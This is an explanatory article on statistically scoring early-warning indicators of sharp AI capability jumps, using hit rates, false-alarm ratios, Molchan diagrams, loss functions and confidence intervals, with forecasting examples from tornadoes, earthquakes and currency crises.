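# Hit rates, false alarms and statistical power when only a few AI capability jumps exist

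## What it means to score a warning indicator on a few jumps

A warning indicator for artificial intelligence (AI) is a quantity that people track because it may change before AI capabilities rise sharply. Capability is how well an AI system does tasks such as writing software or proving theorems. Researchers mostly measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Scoring an indicator means going back over the record and counting how many sharp rises it preceded, how many it missed, and how often it signaled a rise that never came. Economists score recession signals this way. This is harder for AI because the record contains only a handful of sharp rises, so an indicator can easily score well by luck.

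Most proposed indicators concern AI's role in building AI. If AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, progress could speed up and produce AI systems that are better at research. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers named the evidence that would change their minds, most often coding ability. Several pointed to the growing length of the tasks that AI can finish alone, and one would look for AI that makes human researchers ten times as productive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research.

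### Who would act on a warning

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes preliminary evidence that automation could compress years of AI progress into months or less, and urges policymakers to get better information about it now. AI companies, research funders and employers could also use an indicator, but they would act on it differently. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for revising plans that assume slow progress: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, goes further, asking labs to measure early warning signs and, if they see them, to pause development unless they have protective measures in place.

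Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had a stop rule of roughly that kind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced it with more flexible responses in February 2026. The current version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), pairs its threshold for AI-driven acceleration with ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development work, and outside review of its risk reports.

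All of these responses have downsides, and after a false alarm those downsides bring no benefit. Sarma and colleagues weigh the harm of acting too late, such as dangerous capabilities in use without safeguards, against the harm of acting too early, such as rules that favour large incumbents over startups. They add that the harms of acting early are diffuse and easy to underrate. They also advise against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically trigger a response. AI has passed many thresholds that once looked remarkable, without a dramatic change in policy at any single one.

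A single reading can have a large influence on a forecast. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying the pace of work at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had moved their forecast for AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers into 2027. They called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, and named METR's estimate as the biggest single influence on their forecast.

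People disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic had passed the acceleration threshold in its policy, while the company said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. None of them had a record of how often such a reading comes before a larger change.

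### The terms

Suppose an analyst tracks the share of an AI company's code that AI writes, and sets a threshold of 50%. The share is the *indicator*. When it crosses 50%, an *alarm* begins, meaning the analyst now expects a jump for some period. The *warning window* is a fixed time from the start of the alarm, say twelve months. A jump inside a warning window counts as predicted and is called a *hit*, and a jump outside every window is a *miss*. If the window passes without a jump, the alarm was a *false alarm*. The *hit rate* is the number of hits divided by the total number of jumps. *Lead time* is the time from the start of an alarm to the jump that follows it. If the share crosses 50% in January and the jump comes in June, the lead time is five months.

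A plausible indicator is still only a candidate, because only documented events can enter a score. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies a method from intelligence work to the danger that people lose control of AI systems. The method separates indicators, which are behaviours that would in theory signal the danger, from indications, which are documented evidence of those behaviours.

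A *jump* is a rise in AI capability, or in its rate of growth, that is well above the earlier trend under a rule the analyst fixes in advance. Anthropic's policy has such a rule, which requires progress at double both the rate the company would expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. Suppose that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate then means a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year.

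The policy's second condition is that the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. That makes sense for a company worried about automation, but it would spoil a test of an indicator that measures automation. The definition would exclude jumps that came without automation, which are the ones the indicator would miss. For scoring, a jump should count regardless of its cause.

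### Why there are so few jumps

Benchmarks quickly stop distinguishing between new models. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts, and Sarma and colleagues point out that many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s. A test on which every new model scores near the top cannot reveal a jump, however large. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by fitting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to a single scale of capability. This gives a longer series but merges 38 separate records into one.

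Even these longer records are short. The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its capabilities index, but in its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) the index goes back only to March 2022, even with an extra early result added by hand. The data can also be sparse. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first suggestion that the length of tasks AI can complete had begun to grow faster in 2024 was based on six data points.

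Large departures from trend are rare within this short period. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, apart from a possible bend in 2024. Four years of data also have room for at most three jumps if an analyst wants a year of ordinary progress before each one, to establish the trend, and a year after it, to confirm the break. Sarma and colleagues compare forecasting human-level AI with pandemic preparedness and early climate projection, where the events that matter are too rare to give forecasters regular feedback.

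Adding more benchmarks helps less than one might hope, because benchmarks tend to move together. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them, all around the time that reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI cautions that several related changes happened in the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Still, an indicator that warned of that episode has one hit, because counting three would treat a single advance as three independent successes.

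Studies of benchmark scores also find a lot of overlap. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90%, though for only 19 models on five benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites work by Ilić and Gignac on 591 models, in which the average correlation between twelve tests was 0.73 (1 would mean that scores on two tests rise and fall exactly together).

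These figures compare models with one another, and a large recent model usually beats a small old one at nearly everything, so correlations would be high even if each skill had its own separate jumps. Epoch AI's comparison over time is more direct evidence, and its measures did not all agree. The fourth, built on unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code, showed no speed-up. Different AI domains may therefore provide some independent information, though less than the number of benchmarks suggests.

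The number of jumps in the record depends on how a jump is defined. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis. If a jump means at least a doubling of the pace, only the high end of that range would count. The analyst has to fix the definition before scoring, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can choose the one that makes the indicator look best.

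### An invented example

Suppose an analyst watches an indicator for 180 months, during which five jumps occur and the indicator raises eight alarms. The alarms do not overlap, and each lasts the full twelve-month warning window, even if a jump comes early in it. Four jumps come 3, 5, 8 and 11 months after an alarm begins, each during a different alarm. The fifth comes when no alarm is running, and the other four alarms pass without a jump.

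| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Period of observation | 180 months |
| Jumps | 5 |
| Hits | 4 |
| Misses | 1 |
| Lead times of the four hits | 3, 5, 8 and 11 months |
| Alarms | 8 |
| False alarms | 4 |
| Total time under alarm | 96 months |

Fifteen years is generous next to the four or so that Epoch AI's index covers, and five jumps is generous too.

Someone promoting this indicator could truthfully say that it caught 80% of jumps. That figure is the number of hits in the table divided by the number of jumps, so it would be the same whether the indicator had raised no false alarms or ten. A reader couldn't tell from it that an agency acting on every alarm would have acted for nothing half the time.

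The time under alarm also matters, because an alarm that never stopped would have caught all five jumps and been useless as a warning. Eight twelve-month alarms cover 96 months, a little over half of the fifteen-year record, so alarms placed at random would have caught about half the jumps on average.

The hit rate also doesn't measure how early each warning came. Three months' notice and eleven months' notice both count as hits, but a government that needs six months to respond could have acted in time on only two of the four jumps. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* reports Cotra's doubt that a small, understaffed agency could interpret the evidence quickly enough, or warn others credibly enough, for them to respond in time. For such an agency, the hit with three months' notice may have been no more useful than the miss.

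The percentage is based on five events. The announced figure would have been 60% if one of the hits had been a miss, and 100% if the one miss had fallen inside a window.

### Confidence intervals and power

The analyst wants to know the indicator's true hit rate, the share of jumps it would catch over a very long run under the same conditions. Catching four out of five jumps is one small sample of that long run. A *confidence interval* is a range that a statistical method calculates from the sample. If history could run again many times and the analyst calculated a new range after each run, a 95% method would produce ranges that contain the true rate in 95% of the runs. The percentage describes the method, so it does not follow that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside any one range, though people often read it that way. With few jumps, the range is wide and may include both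 excellent and mediocre hit rates. It also accounts only for chance, not for errors that arise if the analyst chose the threshold after looking at the jumps or if future jumps happen in some new way.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects an indicator that really works. A worthless indicator can score well by luck, especially if its alarms cover half the record, so the analyst requires a score that luck would seldom produce. With only a handful of jumps, a good indicator may have to catch every one to reach that score, so failing the test is weak evidence that the indicator is worthless. Epoch AI had the same problem with its fourth measure. It found no speed-up there, but it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models and warned that this left little power to detect a break. More jumps would raise the power, but they will come slowly. The analyst can add jumps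 from several AI domains or from the histories of other technologies, but these raise the power only if the indicator relates to them in much the same way as to the jumps it is meant to predict, and otherwise they add noise.

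## Counting hits, missed jumps and false alarms

The invented indicator's record of five jumps and eight alarms contains hits, misses and false alarms. Weather forecasters also count a fourth outcome, when they gave no warning and nothing happened. The four counts fill a two-by-two table, and most scores for warnings are ratios calculated from these counts.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

The standard example dates from 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting tornadoes east of the Rocky Mountains. Twice a day, for each of eighteen regions, Finley forecast either a tornado or none. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, give the totals for March to May:

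| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits (A) | 72 false alarms (B) | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 misses (C) | 2,680 correct silences (D) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of the 2,803 occasions, an accuracy of 96.6%. According to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, a critic pointed out that never forecasting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Tornadoes came on fewer than 2% of the occasions, so nearly all of Finley's correct forecasts were forecasts of no tornado, which someone who knew nothing about tornadoes could have made.

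Finley did have some skill. If his 100 tornado forecasts had fallen at random, about two would have come true (100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8), but 28 did. Accuracy doesn't reflect this skill, but other ratios from the same table do. The hit rate, A/(A+C), is 28/51, or 55%. The false-alarm ratio, B/(A+B), is 72%. The false-alarm frequency is the number of false alarms per unit of time, here 24 a month across the eighteen regions.

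For Finley, B/(B+D) was 72/2,752, or 2.6%. This is the share of occasions without a tornado on which he still warned of one. Ebert and Milne note that some forecasters call this ratio the false alarm rate. The share of his warnings that were false was much higher, at 72 of 100, so comparing published figures requires checking which denominator each one uses.

Subtracting that 2.6% from the hit rate gives the Peirce score, which C. S. Peirce proposed in the same year. Finley's score is 0.52. A forecaster who always warned would score 1 − 1 = 0, and one who never warned would score 0 − 0 = 0. Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only skill score in the literature that suits rare and severe events.

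### Correct silence has no natural count

Finley's table has a definite number in its fourth cell because Finley forecast at fixed times for fixed regions. An analyst who watches an AI indicator continuously has no fixed occasions to count, so the number of correct silences depends on the unit of time. The invented indicator was silent for 84 of its 180 months, and the missed jump fell in one of those 84. That leaves 83 correct silences if the analyst counts months and more than 2,500 if the analyst counts days.

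Accuracy depends on the unit of time scored. If the five jumps fell in five different years, a forecaster who never warned would have been right in 10 of the 15 years, or 67%. The same forecaster would be 97% accurate if scored by month and 99.9% if scored by day.

Earthquake researchers have the same difficulty. Weather has daily and yearly cycles, but Kagan (2007), in *On earthquake predictability measurement*, points out that earthquakes have no natural time scale for a forecast, so any interval is arbitrary. Researchers can still choose an interval. A team at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, scored tornado warnings by laying a grid over the map and classifying every grid point once a minute. This fills all four cells, but the number in the fourth depends on the grid spacing and the time step.

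Another option is the threat score, which ignores correct silence and divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. It gives 23% for Finley and 4/9, or 44%, for the invented indicator. Ebert and Milne object that a random forecaster's result on scores like this differs from one record to the next. A score of 44% could therefore be better or worse than luck, and the analyst would have to work out which for each record.

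### The alarm fraction and the Molchan diagram

A better solution is to measure the *alarm fraction*, the share of the observation period that falls under alarm, instead of counting silences. For the invented indicator it is 96/180, or 53%, whether the analyst measures in days or years.

The Molchan diagram, named after the seismologist George Molchan, plots the miss rate (misses divided by all jumps) against the alarm fraction. Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008), in *Earthquake Prediction*, explain how to read it. Never warning gives an alarm fraction of 0 and a miss rate of 1, and always warning gives the reverse. Random alarms lie on the straight line between these two points, because alarms covering 30% of the record will on average miss 70% of the events. Useful indicators lie below the line, and a perfect one would lie where both values are zero.

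The invented indicator has an alarm fraction of 0.53 and a miss rate of 0.20. Random alarms covering as much time would miss 0.47 of the jumps on average. The difference, 0.27, equals the hit rate minus the alarm fraction, and Molchan and Keilis-Borok interpret it as the rate of successes beyond chance. With five jumps, the indicator's four hits are only 1.3 more than random alarms would average, a much less impressive result than "four out of five" suggests. The probability of getting four hits by luck alone requires a separate calculation.

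This difference is the Peirce score for continuous time, because the share of quiet slices under alarm approaches the alarm fraction as time slices get shorter. The invented indicator's Peirce score is 0.274 with monthly slices and 0.267 with daily slices, so it changes little, while accuracy varies widely.

Some researchers divide the hit rate by the alarm fraction instead of subtracting. *ANADEF* (2026), an earthquake-forecasting study, warns that this ratio can become enormous when the alarm fraction is close to zero and the sample is small. An indicator that caught one of five jumps, with alarms covering 1% of the record, would have a ratio of 20 despite missing the other four.

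Lowering the threshold brings more alarm time and fewer misses, so changing it moves an indicator along a path on the diagram. Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, use the area above this path to score all thresholds at once. Perfect skill scores 1 and random alarms score one half on average. With five jumps, the miss rate can take only six values, so the path falls in a few large steps and a single jump can change the area substantially.

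The diagonal is a fair standard only if jumps are equally likely at all times. Kagan warns that because earthquakes cluster, testing a method against uniformly random timing biases the result. If AI jumps cluster too, a rule that starts an alarm after every jump could beat the diagonal without measuring anything about AI research.

A similar correction applies when analysts combine several domains. Large earthquakes are so rare in any one region that researchers run the same algorithm in many regions and combine the results, as an analyst might with jumps in coding, mathematics and robotics. Molchan and Keilis-Borok show that the regions can be combined by weighting each one's alarm fraction by its rate of earthquakes. Suppose coding had four jumps and was under alarm 60% of the time, while robotics had one jump and was under alarm 10% of the time. The plain average is 35%, but the weighted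 average is (4 × 60% + 1 × 10%)/5 = 50%. Random alarms with the same coverage would catch half the jumps on average, so an analyst who used the plain average would overstate the indicator's skill. The combined score is also a weighted average of the domains' scores, and coding has four fifths of the weight in this example.

### The noise-to-signal ratio

Economists who study financial crises took the other route and imposed a unit. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1997), in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, a paper that reached a journal in 1998, proposed monitoring economic quantities such as exports and treating an extreme value as a signal that a currency crisis may come within 24 months. They sort every month into one of the four cells. A is now the number of months with a signal and a crisis in the following 24 months, B the months with a signal and no such crisis, C the months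 without a signal before a crisis, and D the rest. The noise-to-signal ratio is

[B/(B+D)] ÷ [A/(A+C)]

The ratio divides the share of quiet months with a signal by the share of pre-crisis months with one. Random signals give a ratio of about 1, and lower is better. As *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) describes, the analyst sets each indicator's threshold by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the lowest ratio.

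This calculation of the ratio for the invented indicator uses a 12-month window and assumes that no two jumps come within a year of each other and that no other alarm runs in the year before a jump. The windows before the five jumps total 60 months, and alarms covered 3 + 5 + 8 + 11 = 27 of them. Alarms also covered 69 of the other 120 months. The ratio is (69/120) ÷ (27/60) = 1.28, which is worse than random, although the same indicator did better than the diagonal of the Molchan diagram.

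Under the scoring rule, alarms run their full twelve months even if the jump they predicted comes sooner. This accounts for 21 of the 69 noisy months. If alarms ended when the jump came, the ratio would be (48/120) ÷ (27/60) = 0.89, which is better than random.

Counting months can also change which indicator looks best. Edison found that the real exchange rate (a currency's value adjusted for prices) ranked first by noise-to-signal ratio but fifteenth by the share of crises with at least one signal beforehand. It gave signals for long stretches before several crises, which added many good months, but gave none before many others. Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart (2000), in *Early Warning System*, report a similar contrast for banking crises. The gap between domestic and foreign interest rates signaled before every crisis, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.73. The real exchange rate had a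 much better ratio, 0.35, but signaled before only 52% of them.

Counting by month can make a small record of AI jumps look large. If an alarm was on for the year before a single jump, that year adds twelve correct months but only one successful prediction.

### Choices that change the score

Edison calls the 24-month window for currency crises "somewhat arbitrary", and any window for AI jumps would be at least as arbitrary. Halving the invented indicator's window from twelve months to six, with each alarm lasting as long as the window, gives a very different record:

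| | 12-month window | 6-month window |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 4 | 2 |
| Misses | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 4 | 6 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 40% |
| False-alarm ratio | 50% | 75% |
| False-alarm frequency | 0.27 a year | 0.40 a year |
| Alarm fraction | 53% | 27% |
| Hit rate minus alarm fraction | 27 points | 13 points |
| Hit rate divided by alarm fraction | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The indicator crossed its threshold on the same eight dates in both columns. The longer window looks far better by hit rate and twice as good by the difference, but the two windows score the same by the ratio. Lengthening the window further would keep improving the hit rate and the false-alarm ratio until every event was predicted and no alarm was false, as Kagan observes of earthquakes, but the alarm fraction would then be 100%.

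The right window depends on what people would do with the warning. The six-month window counts the warnings with three and five months' notice as hits and those with eight and eleven months' notice as misses. For the government that needs six months to respond, this discards the only two useful warnings. That government would do better to require a minimum lead time as well as a maximum.

How broadly the analyst defines the predicted event matters in the same way. Ebert and Milne point out that a forecast is less informative the larger the area it covers, since a tornado somewhere in a state is much more likely than one in a given town. "A jump in some AI domain within a year" is likewise easier to predict than "a jump in coding within a year". Adding domains raises the number of jumps, but if an alarm in one domain counts as a hit when a jump occurs in any of them, some of the extra hits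 come from the looser prediction.

An indicator that hovers around its threshold may cross it several times before one jump. Suppose it crosses in January, falls back, crosses again in July, and a jump comes in October. The analyst would count one hit, since hits count jumps, but could count either one alarm or two. If the analyst counts two, neither is false, so the false-alarm ratio falls even though the indicator predicted no additional jump. In the invented record, splitting one successful alarm into three would lower the ratio from 4/8 to 4/10. Kagan avoids this by extending an alarm already running instead of starting a new one. Under that rule, the January alarm would last until the following July, and the extra months would count toward the alarm fraction.

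Two jumps can also follow one alarm. Both count as hits, though they may be a single advance. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, had this problem with booms in house and share prices, and sometimes merged two booms that came close together. An analyst of AI jumps also needs a merging rule, fixed in advance like the definition of a jump.

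Some alarms will still be open on the day of scoring. An open alarm becomes a success as soon as a jump comes, but it cannot become a false alarm until its window closes. Counting each alarm as soon as its outcome is known therefore makes the recent false-alarm ratio too low. To avoid this, the ratio should leave out every alarm whose window is still open, including those that a jump has already followed. The hit rate and the alarm fraction do not need this correction, because at any moment an alarm is either running or not.

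However, recent jumps complicate the hit rate if they take time to confirm. Alessi and Detken identified 60 booms but could classify only 45 as costly or harmless, because they lacked three years of later economic data for the rest. The AI record covers about four years, so a one-year wait for confirmation would leave about a quarter of it unscored.

People may also act on an alarm, which can change whether a jump follows. If an AI company slows its research after an alarm and no jump follows, the alarm counts as false, even though the slowdown may have prevented the jump. Alessi and Detken note that a central banker who acts on a correct signal and prevents a crisis may still face criticism for tightening too much, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. An alarm could also help cause a jump if rival companies respond by spending more. Scores based on old data mostly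 avoid this problem, because nobody could act on an indicator before anyone had proposed it. For live alarms, the analyst can record what people did and publish the score with and without the alarms that led to action.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

None of these measures determines whether an indicator is worth using, because that depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Alessi and Detken put this into a loss function, a formula that adds up the two kinds of error according to their importance:

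L = θ × C/(A+C) + (1 − θ) × B/(B+D)

The weight θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more concern about misses. A policymaker who never warns misses every event and has a loss of θ, while one who always warns has a loss of 1 − θ. The indicator's *usefulness* is the smaller of these two losses minus L, so it is positive only if L is lower than both. Positive usefulness is much harder to achieve than a noise-to-signal ratio below 1.

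For the invented indicator, the miss rate can be used as the first share and the alarm fraction as the second. With θ at 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.37, lower than the 0.5 from always warning or never warning. With θ at 0.3, the loss is 0.43, compared with 0.3 for never warning. With θ at 0.8, the loss is 0.27, compared with 0.2 for always warning. The indicator is useful only when θ is between 0.4 and 0.7.

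The same limits are easier to grasp in months. The indicator's alarms covered 96 months and caught four jumps, or 24 months for each. Warning all the time would add the remaining 84 months and catch the fifth. A government should therefore ignore the indicator if it would accept fewer than 24 months of precautions to avoid missing one jump, and keep its precautions in place permanently if it would accept more than 84. With the six-month window, the indicator is useful over a narrower range, from 24 to 44 months, and the twelve-month window does better throughout that range.

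Molchan and Keilis-Borok derive the best policy for losses of this kind, which is to warn whenever the current chance of an event exceeds the loss from the alarm divided by the loss from a miss. If missing a jump is as bad as 50 months of precautions, the government should warn whenever the chance of a jump in the coming month is above 2%. The rule changes if switching an alarm on and off causes a loss of its own, such as reduced trust after repeated false alarms. The best decision for this month alone may then not be part of the best policy for the whole period.

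People weigh misses and false alarms differently. Ebert and Milne report that severe-weather forecasters generally regard a miss as the worse error and so tend to warn too often. Alessi and Detken believe central bankers consider false alarms worse, with θ below 0.5, partly because the public would blame them for ending a boom on a false alarm. AI policy has no settled value, but an analyst can publish the range of weights over which the indicator is useful instead of choosing one for the reader.

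Economists also disagree about the formula. Setting θ at 0.5 gives equal weight to the shares of errors rather than to single errors, so in a record with five jumps in 180 months, one missed jump counts as much as 36 months of alarm. Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, therefore adds the frequency of crises to the formula. Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers’ loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, reply that this makes the results too sensitive to small changes in the weight and is hard to use for policy. With so few AI jumps, their frequency is also uncertain. A sixth jump in the same period would change the 36 months to 30. It is safer to state directly how many months of alarm count as much as one miss.

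The loss function can also mislead if the analyst uses it to choose the threshold after seeing the jumps. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, found that thresholds chosen this way are unstable as new data arrive and fit past crises at the expense of predicting later ones. Alessi and Detken tried to imitate real-time use by calculating trends and thresholds only from data up to each date. But they had to use the whole record to choose how extreme a value should trigger a warning, because choosing it at each date would have required at least one earlier costly boom. An analyst with five AI capability jumps is in much the same position, and any jump used to set the threshold can't independently test it.

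## What a handful of jumps can show about a hit rate

The invented indicator caught four of its five jumps, but its true hit rate could be far from 80%. Statisticians can calculate the range of true rates consistent with a given record, and the calculation is easiest when the indicator caught every jump.

### The exact interval

Suppose an indicator caught all three jumps in a record. If its true hit rate is p and the jumps are independent, the probability of three hits is p³. An indicator with a true rate of 50% would get a perfect score one time in eight, so a perfect score is only weak evidence against that rate. With a true rate of 20%, it would get a perfect score only once in 125 times. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, 95% interval excludes rates that would produce three hits less than 2.5% of the time. Solving p³ = 0.025 gives 29%, so the interval runs from 29% to 100%. *Interval Estimation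 for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) compares this method with several others.

An imperfect score needs a calculation at each end. For four hits out of five, the lower limit is the rate at which four or more hits would have a probability of 2.5%:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025

The first term has a factor of five because the single miss could be any of the five jumps. Solving for p gives a lower limit of 28%. The upper limit is the hit rate at which four or fewer hits would have a probability of 2.5%, so 1 − p⁵ = 0.025, which gives 99.5%. An indicator that catches four of five jumps might therefore miss most jumps in the long run, or almost none.

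This table compares the exact interval with two alternatives, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals:

| Hits | Exact | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 9–99% | 21–94% | 18–96% |
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% | 44–100% | 46–100% |
| 4 of 5 | 28–99.5% | 38–96% | 37–98% |
| 5 of 5 | 48–100% | 57–100% | 62–100% |
| 8 of 10 | 44–97% | 49–94% | 50–96% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% | 72–100% | 78–100% |

The confidence interval for a hit rate narrows slowly as jumps accumulate. An indicator that caught 16 of 20 jumps would have an exact interval of 56% to 94%, and one that caught 40 of 50 would have 66% to 90%. All of these intervals assume that jumps are independent, so they are too narrow if several jumps belong to one advance.

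### Choosing between intervals

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n), where n is the number of jumps. This formula fails badly with only a few jumps. Four hits out of five give a range of 45% to 115%, and five out of five give 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports poor coverage from this kind of formula when language models are tested on few questions, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

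The Wilson interval comes from asking which true rates lie close enough to the observed one, using the spread that each candidate rate would produce. For k hits its limits are

[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²)

with z = 1.96. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a weak assumption about the rate. Brown and colleagues recommend either one for samples of up to 40 and call the exact interval "wastefully conservative". With five jumps and a true rate of 80%, the exact method produces a range containing the truth 99.3% of the time, while the Wilson method does so 94.2% of the time, much closer to the intended 95%.

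The exact method guarantees that its range will contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but the Wilson method does not. If the true rate is 97%, the Wilson range for five jumps contains it only 86% of the time, because a single miss lowers the upper limit to 96%. The plain Jeffreys interval can also contain the true rate too rarely when that rate is near 0% or 100%. For a perfect score, Brown and colleagues' correction replaces the Jeffreys lower limit with the exact one, so the range for five out of five is again 48% to 100%.

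The choice of method makes little difference for four hits out of five, because all three intervals include 53%, the average hit rate of random alarms that cover as much of the record as the invented indicator's alarms do. It matters more for a perfect score, because the exact interval includes 53% and the other two exclude it. An analyst should pick the method before scoring, and the exact one is safer for anyone who would rely on the lower limit.

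### How much a prior matters

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each hit rate was before anyone looked at the jumps, and updates it with the record of hits and misses. Anyone who accepts the prior can then say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in a particular range.

For hit rates the arithmetic is simple. The usual priors belong to the beta family, and a beta prior works like a number of imaginary hits and misses added to the real ones. The Jeffreys prior adds half a hit and half a miss. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, adds one of each. Someone who has seen many promising indicators fail might add five hits and five misses, and an enthusiast might add eight hits and two misses. After four real hits and one real miss, they would believe the following:

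| Prior | Average estimate | 95% range | Probability that the true rate is above 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 75% | 37–98% | 89% |
| Uniform | 71% | 36–96% | 86% |
| Sceptical | 60% | 35–82% | 71% |
| Enthusiastic | 80% | 57–95% | 99% |

After the same five jumps, the sceptic's and the enthusiast's estimates of the hit rate differ by 20 percentage points because they started with different priors, each weighted as heavily as ten observed jumps. After 40 hits in 50 jumps, their estimates would be 75% and 80%.

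A strong prior can be justified if it rests on a real record, such as how often similar indicators worked elsewhere. Otherwise, the narrower range it gives for the hit rate reflects only the analyst's confidence. Publishing results under at least a sceptical and an enthusiastic prior lets readers see how much of the conclusion comes from the jumps rather than the prior.

### The range on false alarms

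False alarms need a different calculation because there is no fixed number of chances to raise one. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently at a steady average rate. The invented indicator raised four false alarms in 15 years. The lower limit on the expected count is 1.09, at which the probability of four or more false alarms is 2.5%. The upper limit is 10.24, at which the probability of four or fewer is also 2.5%. Dividing by 15 gives 0.07 to 0.68 false alarms a year, or about one every 14 years to two every three years.

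The false-alarm ratio is just as uncertain. Four of the eight alarms were false, and the exact interval for that share is 16% to 84%.

If an indicator is expected to raise λ false alarms over a period, the probability that it raises none is e^(−λ). This falls to 5% when λ is about 3, so dividing three by the length of a record with no false alarms gives an approximate 95% upper limit on their rate. This shortcut is known as the *rule of three*. Ten years without a false alarm are still compatible with about 0.3 a year. For four years, roughly the period Epoch AI's capabilities index covers, the limit is 0.75 a year, so an agency that saw no false alarms in that time could still face three in the next four years without any change in the indicator.

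The Poisson model is only approximate for long alarms. Twelve-month alarms that cannot overlap can begin at most once a year, so their counts vary less than Poisson counts would. But a noisy stretch of data may set off several false alarms in a row, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the model implies.

### Testing against random alarms

A range for the hit rate doesn't show whether the indicator is better than luck. If jumps are independent and equally likely at any time, the probability that each one lands inside an alarm by luck equals the alarm fraction. The number of lucky hits then follows the binomial distribution, which the exact interval also uses. Zechar and Jordan propose a test based on this distribution for a single set of earthquake alarms.

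The invented indicator's alarm fraction was 96/180, or 0.533. The probability of at least four lucky hits is

5 × 0.533⁴ × 0.467 + 0.533⁵ = 0.23

The *p-value* is the probability that luck alone would do at least as well as the indicator. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is 5% or less. Nearly one time in four, worthless alarms covering the same amount of time would hit at least four of the five jumps, so the indicator's four hits are weak evidence that it works.

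The p-value depends heavily on the false alarms. Each one removed from the invented record takes away twelve months of alarm and leaves the hits unchanged:

| False alarms | Alarm fraction | p-value for 4 of 5 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.087 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.045 |
| 0 | 27% | 0.020 |

The hit rate is 80% in every row. Four hits out of five are significant only if alarms cover no more than about 34% of the record. Shortening the window to six months cuts the hits to two and the alarm fraction to 27%, which gives a p-value of 0.40.

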